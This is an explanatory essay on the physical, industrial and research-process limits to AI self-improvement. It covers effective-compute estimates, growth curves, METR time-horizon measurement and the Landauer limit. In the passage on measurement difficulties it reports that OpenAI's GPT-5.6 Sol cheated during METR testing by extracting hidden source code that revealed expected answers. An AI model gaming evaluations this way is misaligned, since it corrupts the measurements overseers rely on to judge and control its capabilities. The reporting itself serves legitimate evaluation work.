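# Physical and mechanistic limits on AI self-improvement and large-scale computation

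## The forecasts and the kinds of limit they could meet

Recursive self-improvement means AI contributing to the research that produces better AI, with or without people in the loop. Some forecasters expect it to cause an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI-driven research makes AI progress very fast and accelerating. Some also expect the resulting systems to devote planets, or most of a star's energy output, to computation. People usually argue about these forecasts in terms of intelligence, but the forecasts also imply a number of operations, an amount of electricity and a number of months between one system and the next. Physics, industry and the nature of research limit all of these quantities, so a reader can check a forecast against those limits without first defining intelligence.

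The self-improvement forecast goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes explicit that the design work has to repeat, with the first AI building a second and the second a third, each better at AI research than its predecessor.

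The first step of Good's argument follows almost immediately from his definition, but the explosion does not. His premises leave open how much better each successor would be, how long it would take to build, and whether designing it needs anything besides thought, such as chips to run experiments on. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth). That date has passed, which counts against his timing more than his argument, since the argument doesn't depend on a date.

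AI companies now report that AI speeds up their own research (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). It is still unclear whether this feedback loop will become strong enough to accelerate AI progress without more computing power or more human researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) raise this question in the title of their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Chan and Winter's colleagues on the paper include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

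The other family of forecasts concerns matter. Computronium is matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) uses "Jupiter brain" to mean a computing system on the planetary scale or larger. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) uses its title term to mean an enormous computer that might be built as shells around a star. Sandberg expects such large computers because, he argues, the parts of a growing civilisation compete for resources and expand to fill any available niche, so its information processing grows exponentially until physical law or technology stops it, or until it enters some other regime. On that view, self-improvement might eventually lead to these computers if nothing stopped it earlier.

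### Units

AI computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so an increase of 3 OOMs followed by 2 more is an increase of 5 OOMs, or a factor of 100,000. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the FLOP, effective compute triples with the same hardware.

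*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates the recent growth of effective compute from three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10, or one order of magnitude (OOM) a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. The result is very sensitive to the factors, though. The report also cites an estimate of 6 times a year for algorithms, and using 6 instead of 3 would multiply the decade's growth by another 2¹⁰, or about three more OOMs.

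### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, splits Good's single loop into three. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques developers apply to a model after training, and the better AI then improves them again. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories makes better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories to produce more chips.

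Forethought expects AI to take over these loops in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can train on their own workflows and data. Hardware researchers mostly work outside AI companies, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and must run their experiments in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robotics, an area of AI where progress has been relatively slow.

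Since the earlier loops would keep running when later ones start, three kinds of explosion are possible. In a software explosion, software improvements alone are enough for rapid and accelerating progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs improvements in chip technology, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main time lag | Room to grow | Explosion with the loops above it | Total room |
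|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | About 12 OOMs | Software | About 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 6 OOMs | AI-technology | About 18 OOMs |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 5 OOMs with energy captured on Earth; 9 more with all the Sun's output | Full-stack | About 23 OOMs, or 32 |

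Some of these estimates are much better supported than others. The 6 OOMs for chip technology are based on a known physical constraint, the Landauer limit, which is the least heat released when one bit is erased. Forethought estimates that only about 2 of the 6 are possible with the present way of making chips. The 12 OOMs for software (13 in the essay's own summary) assume that the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. A human learns with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves 5 OOMs before AI learns as efficiently as people do. The other 7 are Forethought's guess at how far software could go beyond the brain, with very wide uncertainty. The software estimate is the largest in the sum and the least supported, so a total such as 23 OOMs is no more reliable than that estimate.

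The division into loops is more useful than the totals because a limit that stops one loop need not stop the others. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows after about 3 orders of magnitude, and growth later continues through chips and factories, slowly at first. Anyone who claims that an obstacle rules out an intelligence explosion therefore has to specify which kind of explosion they mean.

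### Four kinds of limit

Physical laws apply to every design. No signal travels faster than light, so, as Sandberg points out, the parts of a large computer can exchange data only with a delay. Light takes nearly half a second to cross a body as wide as Jupiter, and a processor running at 5 GHz completes more than two billion cycles in that time. This delay doesn't rule out a computer of that size, known as a Jupiter brain, but its distant parts would have to work largely on their own.

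Resources are the energy and material a builder can reach, so this limit rises as the builder gains access to more. The Sun radiates roughly two billion times as much light as falls on the Earth, which agrees with the 9 extra orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for collecting all of it. The builder would first have to gain that access, however. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Matrioshka Brain*, a short article in an undergraduate physics journal, that a structure built around a star to power computation with its light would need more resources than are currently available.

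Engineering limits apply to a particular technology, and engineers have often found ways round them. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives the example of the lasers that print circuits on silicon. Diffraction limits how small a spot a lens can focus light to. With modern optics the smallest feature should be the wavelength divided by 2.8, which is 69 nanometres for a 193-nanometre laser, so 65-nanometre features should have been impossible. Manufacturers still used these lasers for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations and then for 14, partly by altering the mask, the stencil the light passes through, so that the blurred image came out as they wanted. Engineers have not always found a way, though. The industry once forecast 10 GHz processors for the 45-nanometre generation, but they reached only 3 to 4 GHz.

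Markov's review also shows that physical and engineering limits can be far apart. Two derivations from basic physics put the end of Moore's law, the periodic doubling of the number of transistors on a given area of chip, 150 and 600 years away. The industry's consensus at the time was 10 to 20 years, for technological and economic reasons. The physical figures were far too loose to predict the next decade's chips. The industry's figure was much more informative, but it rested on a judgement about what engineers would invent.

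Limits can also arise from the dynamics of the research process. Sandberg mentions "software limits", such as the difficulty of problems and of acquiring information, but sets them aside because his subject is physics. For self-improvement, they may matter most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of human labour, where AI can do only part of the research, and of the computing power needed for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. If AI does half the work of a project a hundred times faster but cannot help with the other half, the whole project goes slightly less than twice as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed.

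*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports sixteen interviews that touched on possible constraints. Computing power came up in eleven and data in five. These counts reflect opinions, and the interviewees disagreed about how serious the constraints were. Some saw limited computing power as an engineering problem that more building would solve.

### How far, how fast and how soon

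Whatever its source, a limit can act as a ceiling, which fixes how far growth can go, as a speed limit, which fixes how fast it can go, or as a delay, which fixes how soon the next stage can begin. Arguments about AI forecasts often slide from one to another. Forethought's estimates of room to grow are ceilings, for example, and a ceiling carries no date. At the recent pace of one OOM a year, 12 OOMs would last twelve years. Forethought also considers a theoretical top speed at which effective compute doubles every day or so. Since 12 OOMs are about 40 doublings, progress at that speed would use up the same room in about 40 days. (The ceiling does have some indirect influence on speed, because a higher one leaves more time to accelerate.)

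A process can improve itself repeatedly and still level off, so *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research literature, distinguishes "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving". Ord lists several ceilings that growth might hit well below any limit on intelligence itself: the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, or a lack of training data in some field.

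Speed limits affect the growth curve differently. Ord shows that growth eventually becomes linear if something caps the amount that AI can gain in a year, and exponential if something caps the percentage gain. The most obvious delay is the years it takes to build a chip factory, during which a better chip design changes nothing. A delay that recurs in every round of improvement also acts as a speed limit. If each round doubles what AI can do and no round takes less than three months, growth cannot exceed sixteenfold a year.

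### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Many models of self-improvement start from the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is some measure of AI capability, t is time, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability feeds into further growth. With r = 0 capability has no effect on the pace, and A grows in a straight line. With r = 1 the pace is proportional to A, which gives exponential growth. When r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table starts all three curves at 1 with k = 0.1 a year, and uses r = 2 for the hyperbolic one.

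| Years | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

An exponential always takes the same time to double. The hyperbolic curve takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, and these intervals add up to 10 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity in this way. The claim is that a hyperbola might describe a large part of the growth before some limit takes effect. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any finite system to bend such a curve into an S well before the infinite point. They add that nobody knows where those frictions would set in for AI research.

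A growth curve alone is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it. After two years the three columns in the table differ by about 4 per cent, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI, though the processes behind them lead to entirely different outcomes. The shape of a curve also depends on the scale. Progress in computer chess looks roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating of players, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and the same progress is exponential when plotted as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same problem arises when effective compute is used as a proxy for capability. If every equal step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute, then exponential growth in effective compute gives only linear growth in capability. Genewein and colleagues leave open where between linear and exponential the growth in capability actually falls.

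Different causes can also produce the same growth curve. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a factor of 2.5 of that comes from larger budgets, which investors could supply even if AI contributed nothing to research. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Judging whether a trend will continue requires knowing what drives it and which of those inputs could run short.

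The checks therefore begin by restating a forecast as quantities. They then compare those quantities with physical law, with real chips and unbuilt designs, and with the power, materials and construction time available on Earth and in space. Later checks cover the dynamics of research, including whether each improvement speeds up the next, whether computing power or data would hold the work back, and how long each round takes. They also cover what greater intelligence could do. The last check derives tests that could show the forecast to be wrong.

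## Restating a forecast as quantities

A forecast that AI will improve itself into superintelligence has no units, so nobody can compare it with a limit until someone restates it as quantities. The restated forecast should specify what improves, such as the amount of computation it takes to train a model to a given standard. It should also specify the mechanism, which might be better algorithms, better chips or simply more chips, and the inputs it uses up. A reader can then work out how many operations the forecast requires. Dividing the operations by the number a machine performs per joule gives the energy, and dividing the energy by the time allowed gives the power. The number of chips and power stations determines how many kilograms of material are needed, and the pace at which people or robots can build them determines how many years the work takes.

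The steps are easiest to follow for a training run that has already happened. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that the company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 chips, or about 100 days on 100,000 chips. Including cooling, networking and other overheads, the run used 310 gigawatt-hours (1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules), or roughly 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. It cost about $490 million, consumed some 750,000 tonnes of water and released about 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The chips, buildings and turbines also have mass, which matters more when a forecast requires new factories. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague, so these figures are all uncertain.

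Suppose a forecast calls for a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times as much as Grok 4's. On the same hardware, it would use 62 terawatt-hours, about what seven large nuclear reactors produce in a year, and cost nearly $100 billion. But if better algorithms made each operation 200 times as useful, xAI could reach the same effective compute with the FLOP it used for Grok 4, using 1/200 as much electricity. Energy use therefore can't be calculated from a forecast of effective compute unless the forecaster says how much of the growth comes from software.

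### Forethought's estimate of the room to grow

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) is Forethought's fullest calculation of how much effective compute could grow. Its estimates for chips and energy are the same as those in the earlier table of feedback loops, but its estimate for software is about 13 OOMs instead of 12, which brings the total to 33 OOMs if all the Sun's output is used. Davidson et al. call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also set aside human constraints such as regulation.

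The first 5 OOMs of the software estimate are the gap between 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning and 10²⁹ FLOP for training an advanced AI. Spread over thirty years, or roughly a billion seconds, the human figure implies a brain that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The AI figure is for GPT-6, which was still hypothetical in February 2025. Davidson and colleagues reach it by assuming the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 will be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. They also assume a GPT-6 operation is as useful as a brain operation.

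The rest of the estimate concerns how far software could outperform the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and the material they learn from could be much better. The brain's algorithms may also leave room for improvement, since they evolved through blind search under biological constraints. Davidson puts the gain from better data and algorithms at 4 to 12 OOMs. Adding the first 5 OOMs gives a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

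A gain of 13 OOMs, the midpoint of the range, would cut the computation needed to train an AI at the level of a human expert from 10²⁹ FLOP to 10¹⁶. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so a single chip could train that AI in ten seconds. At the low end of the range the same chip would need a little over a day, and at the high end a thousandth of a second. None of this is obviously impossible, but only the first 5 OOMs have support from an existing system, the brain. Even that comparison counts only the brain's computation after birth, so it leaves out whatever evolution had already built in.

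The first 5 OOMs also depend on the guess about GPT-6, but a published figure can replace that guess. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question put to forecasters, cites Grok 4 as the largest model to date in September 2025. Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run in July 2026. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times the human figure, or 2.7 OOMs more. Using this figure lowers the software range to 6.7 to 14.7 OOMs, with a midpoint of 10.7, and the overall total from 33 to just under 31 OOMs.

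This substitution works only if Grok 4 is as capable as the person in the comparison. If it is weaker, a model of the same design would need more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match that person, and the gap would widen again, perhaps to the original 5 orders of magnitude or more.

No one has published training compute estimates for the closed models of 2026, and estimates for older closed models are imprecise. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but labels the figure speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ probable. Epoch also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would come in late 2028, a little over three years after Grok 4.

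### Why the choice of measure matters

Effective compute at least has a definition, but most forecasts are about ability, which, as Ord points out, has no agreed unit. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Some would measure what a system can do, and others how efficiently it learns to do new things. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide what numbers to attach to the ranks.

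A forecast of "linear" or "exponential" progress has to specify the scale on which progress is measured, as the Elo ratings mentioned earlier show. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 to odds of a hundred to one. If a program gains 50 points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third each year. After 40 years it has gained 2,000 points, and its odds have improved by a factor of 100,000.

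Whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on the scale in the same way. A quantity that grows as e^(t²) outpaces every exponential, but its logarithm is t², which any exponential eventually overtakes. Ord shows that singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, is more robust. If a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm, and the growth is therefore singular on both scales. This holds only for measures that grow without limit together.

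Two measures of the same system can disagree about whether its growth becomes infinite. For example, a system that gets none of its tasks right at first and improves by ten percentage points a year reaches 100% after ten years. The average number of tasks it attempts for each failure is 1 at the start, 2 after five years, 10 after nine and infinite after ten, which are the values in the hyperbolic column of the earlier table of growth curves. At that point the system has only stopped making mistakes on that set of tasks. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way of measuring and disappears on another scale.

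Real claims about AI research have the same problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Yet employees using its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The larger figure comes from informal polls and interviews. It describes people's own work, while the smaller one describes the resulting models, so 12 is the wrong quantity to use in a forecast of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,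 so outsiders have limited means of checking either figure.

### Time horizons and their measurement ceiling

Many forecasts avoid abstract scores by using METR's time horizon, whose unit is familiar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the attempts that succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

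p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, like new hires, so an experienced employee might finish the same task sooner. Results also vary among tasks of similar length, which the curve doesn't show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another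 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If a model completed every task, however long, the curve would never fall to 50% and the horizon would be infinite. As Ord notes, that would show perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning after training. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly.

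METR had trouble measuring time horizons far short of infinity. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The suite was still too easy to measure the next models well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to put an upper bound on its ability. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol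 cheats on software tests*.

Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

Cheating caused an even larger discrepancy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one task extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. The model's horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts, and METR considered neither figure reliable. The figures differ by more than four and a half doublings, which is about a year and a half of progress at the pace METR's chart had shown, one doubling every four months.

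METR responded by making the tests longer and less tidy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities continued to improve exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. With longer tasks, METR can measure longer time horizons, but it still can't treat a horizon for programming as one for research as a whole.

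Figures from inside AI companies show the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work was only a few hours, when METR's benchmark had already put a leading model at 16 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about AI's present abilities and how fast they are growing. He has a good case about present abilities, but the rate of growth is harder to judge. He finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, but the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October.

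### Common errors

Adding up the most that each source of growth could supply gives an upper limit, not a prediction. The table shows how much Forethought's total changes, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), under other assumptions.

| Source of growth | As published | With Grok 4's compute | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 17 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
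| Energy from the Sun | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 33 | 30.7 | 10.7 | 37 |

The low column combines Grok 4's compute with the smallest gain beyond the brain. It assumes that chipmaking methods stay the same and that AI's share of electricity grows a hundredfold, with no new energy sources. The published total combines a midpoint for software with near-maximum values for everything else. If each of the four sources independently had an even chance of reaching its published figure, the chance of all four doing so would be one in sixteen. They may not be independent, since an AI able to perfect chips might also be good at building solar collectors. Even so, Davidson and colleagues expect that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit.

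Effective compute can also grow without AI becoming more intelligent. A thousandfold gain could go into running a thousand times as many copies of an existing AI. Ord observes that many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion describe this kind of growth, which he calls a labour explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But more computation helps with some tasks more than others. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord suggests that ability may level off where no such check exists. In that case, effective compute could rise by many orders of magnitude while a model got hardly any better at choosing research questions.

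The last common error is leaving out time. A ceiling doesn't imply a date for reaching it, and dividing the 33 OOMs by a single average rate would give a misleading date, because a new algorithm can spread through a company's computers in days, while a new power station takes years to build.

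## Checking the forecast against the laws of physics

Physical laws set a minimum for the heat a computer releases and maximums for its speed and memory.

### The least heat for erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out how little heat a computer must release when it erases information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before, so two possible states become one. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Erasure therefore lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q/T, which gives the Landauer limit:

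Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. At 3 K, it is enough for a hundred times as many. Refrigerating a computer on Earth doesn't capture this gain, because moving one joule of heat from 3 K to surroundings at 300 K takes at least 99 joules of work, which brings the minimum total energy per bit back to the room-temperature figure. A computer benefits only if it can release its heat directly into something very cold, such as deep space.

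Dividing a forecast's power supply by the limit gives the maximum rate of bit erasures. A one-gigawatt data centre at 300 K can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. If each FLOP erased 1,000 bits, an illustrative figure, the training run of 10²⁹ FLOP discussed earlier would need at least 80 megawatt-hours. On the hardware that trained Grok 4, it would need 62 terawatt-hours.

### What experiments have confirmed

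For about fifty years nobody could test the Landauer limit, because erasing a bit releases so little heat. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a memory made of one microscopic particle in a liquid, held in a trap with two wells. Which well the particle is in determines the bit's value. As they erased the bit more and more slowly, the average heat settled at the limit.

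The earliest test of this kind, in 2012, did not erase the bit completely and needed corrections. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided the problem with a higher barrier between the wells. They lowered the barrier, tilted the trap towards one well, raised the barrier again and removed the tilt, so the particle finished in the same well wherever it had started. Extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with a predicted kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. In a control experiment they left out the tilt, so the particle could finish in either well and the bit was not erased. The work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, which ties the work in the main experiment to the erasure rather than to moving the trap.

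Some single runs took less work than the limit, which applies only to the average across runs. Jun and colleagues counted only the work done on the particle, not the electricity used by the laser, camera and computer.

Faster erasure takes more work. In the same experiment, the extra work was inversely proportional to the time taken, and erasing a bit in 15 seconds required about three times the limit. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a much faster memory, a tiny beam that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. Slow erasure came within 1% of the limit. When they erased a bit in less than about two vibrations, heat had no time to escape and the memory warmed up. For a memory that exchanges almost no heat during the erasure, the theoretical minimum rises from 0.69 kT to 1 kT, before adding any extra work due to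 speed. These experiments confirm the limit for single bits at speeds far below those of a working chip.

### Objections to the limit

Landauer's principle has always had critics. In the 2014 paper *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation*, some of them complain that critics and defenders no longer talk to each other.

Part of the dispute is about what erasure means. *Response to "Comment on 'Zero and negative energy dissipation at information-theoretic erasure'"* (2016) points out that a memory left alone for long enough loses its contents without dissipating any energy. But the memory then holds a random bit, and Landauer's limit applies to setting that bit to a known value, which has to happen before the memory can be used again.

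The critics' 2014 paper also argues that the bits in an ordinary computer are not random. The program and its input determine each bit, so its entropy is zero both before and after erasure, and the entropy of the surroundings does not have to rise to compensate. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, answers a version of this argument in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011). He explains that a mechanism that can erase either value has to free the bit from its old state before forcing it into the new one. He compares this to letting a gas expand into twice its volume without doing any work, and then compressing it again. The compression takes kT ln 2 of energy, and the expansion recovers none of it. Erasing known data therefore takes as much energy as erasing random data, and that energy is wasted, since a different program could have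 avoided using it.

The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton proposed a machine that seems to escape the limit. It runs one of two subroutines depending on a stored bit, and each subroutine resets the bit from a known value. Bennett finds that the erasure happens when both subroutines return to the same starting instruction. The machine then holds no trace of which one it ran, so two states have become one, and this step must dissipate the heat that the limit requires.

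*An entropic analysis of approximate quantum error correction* (2013) lists the quantum flux parametron, a superconducting device, as another proposed exception, and describes the objections as answered only "to a certain extent".

Earman and Norton also object that the principle adds nothing to the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett largely concedes this and defends the principle mainly as a useful explanation. The concession makes little difference when checking a forecast, because a computer that beat the limit would still violate the second law.

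The second law does allow erasure to use up a resource other than energy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes a scheme that erases information using the angular momentum of a reservoir of spinning particles instead of energy. But the particles would have to start out ordered, and erasure would disorder them, so a builder would need a continuing supply of ordered particles.

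### Computing without erasing

Bennett gives explicit models of computers that can dissipate arbitrarily little heat per step, provided they never discard information. The models are a reply to some critics' claim that every operation dissipates at least kT ln 2 of heat, whether or not it erases anything. If that claim were true, heat would limit all computation.

Ordinary logic constantly discards information. For example, AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate is a reversible alternative. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

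In 1973 Bennett showed that any computation can run reversibly. The computer saves a record of each step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backwards to remove the record, leaving only the input and the answer. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* states that this method increases the running time by no more than a constant factor, but that the record takes up memory in proportion to the number of steps.

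Bennett's 1989 method saves memory by recomputing parts of the record. It divides the program into jⁿ segments and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the working memory, after only some of them. The reversible version runs (2j − 1)ⁿ segments and needs n(j − 1) + 1 checkpoints. The designer can choose j and n:

| Segments in the original program | j | n | Segments run reversibly | Checkpoints | Slowdown |
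|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,999 | 1,000 | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 6,859 | 28 | 7 times |
| 1,024 | 2 | 10 | 59,049 | 11 | 58 times |

*Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* reports a method that keeps memory use proportional to the original program's, but the method's running time can grow exponentially. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* notes that, as a compromise, a limited amount of erasing reduces the memory required. All these figures are for converting an arbitrary program, and a program written for reversible hardware from the start might do better.

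Reversible computers also save energy by running slowly. In most of Bennett's models, the heat per step is proportional to the speed and reaches zero only when the machine stops. Ten machines running at a tenth of the speed therefore do the same work as one fast machine and produce a tenth of the heat, but the energy savings have to cover the cost of the extra hardware. In theory, a "ballistic" computer, which works like colliding billiard balls, could run at a constant speed without producing heat, but it would need complete isolation from outside disturbances.

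Every real machine makes errors, and correcting an error means discarding the information about what went wrong. A computer that makes N errors a second must therefore release at least N × kT ln 2 watts of heat. At 300 K, that is only 0.3 watts even for 10²⁰ errors a second, but the formula leaves out the energy used by the machinery that detects them. Bennett wrote that the thermodynamics of error correction appeared to be in its infancy. Computation below the Landauer limit is therefore physically possible, but nobody can yet state how much extra memory, time and hardware it would require in a full-sized computer.

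### Speed per unit of energy

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change from one state to a distinct one, meaning a state that a measurement can always tell apart from the first. A quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes distinct from the original when these oscillations cancel out, which takes longer if the energies are low. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the time t is at least

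t ≥ h/4E

where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the average energy above the lowest the system can have. The proof rests on the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which is true for every x from zero up. For a part with energy Eₙ, set x = 2πEₙt/h, then average over all the parts. When the state becomes distinct, the average cosine and the average sine are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h.

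A system that alternates between two states can switch up to 4E/h times a second. One that passes through a long series of different states can change at only half that rate, or 3 × 10³³ times a second for each joule. These joules are energy the computer contains, whereas the Landauer limit applies to energy it turns into heat. Dividing the same energy among more processors doesn't raise the total rate, because each processor runs more slowly.

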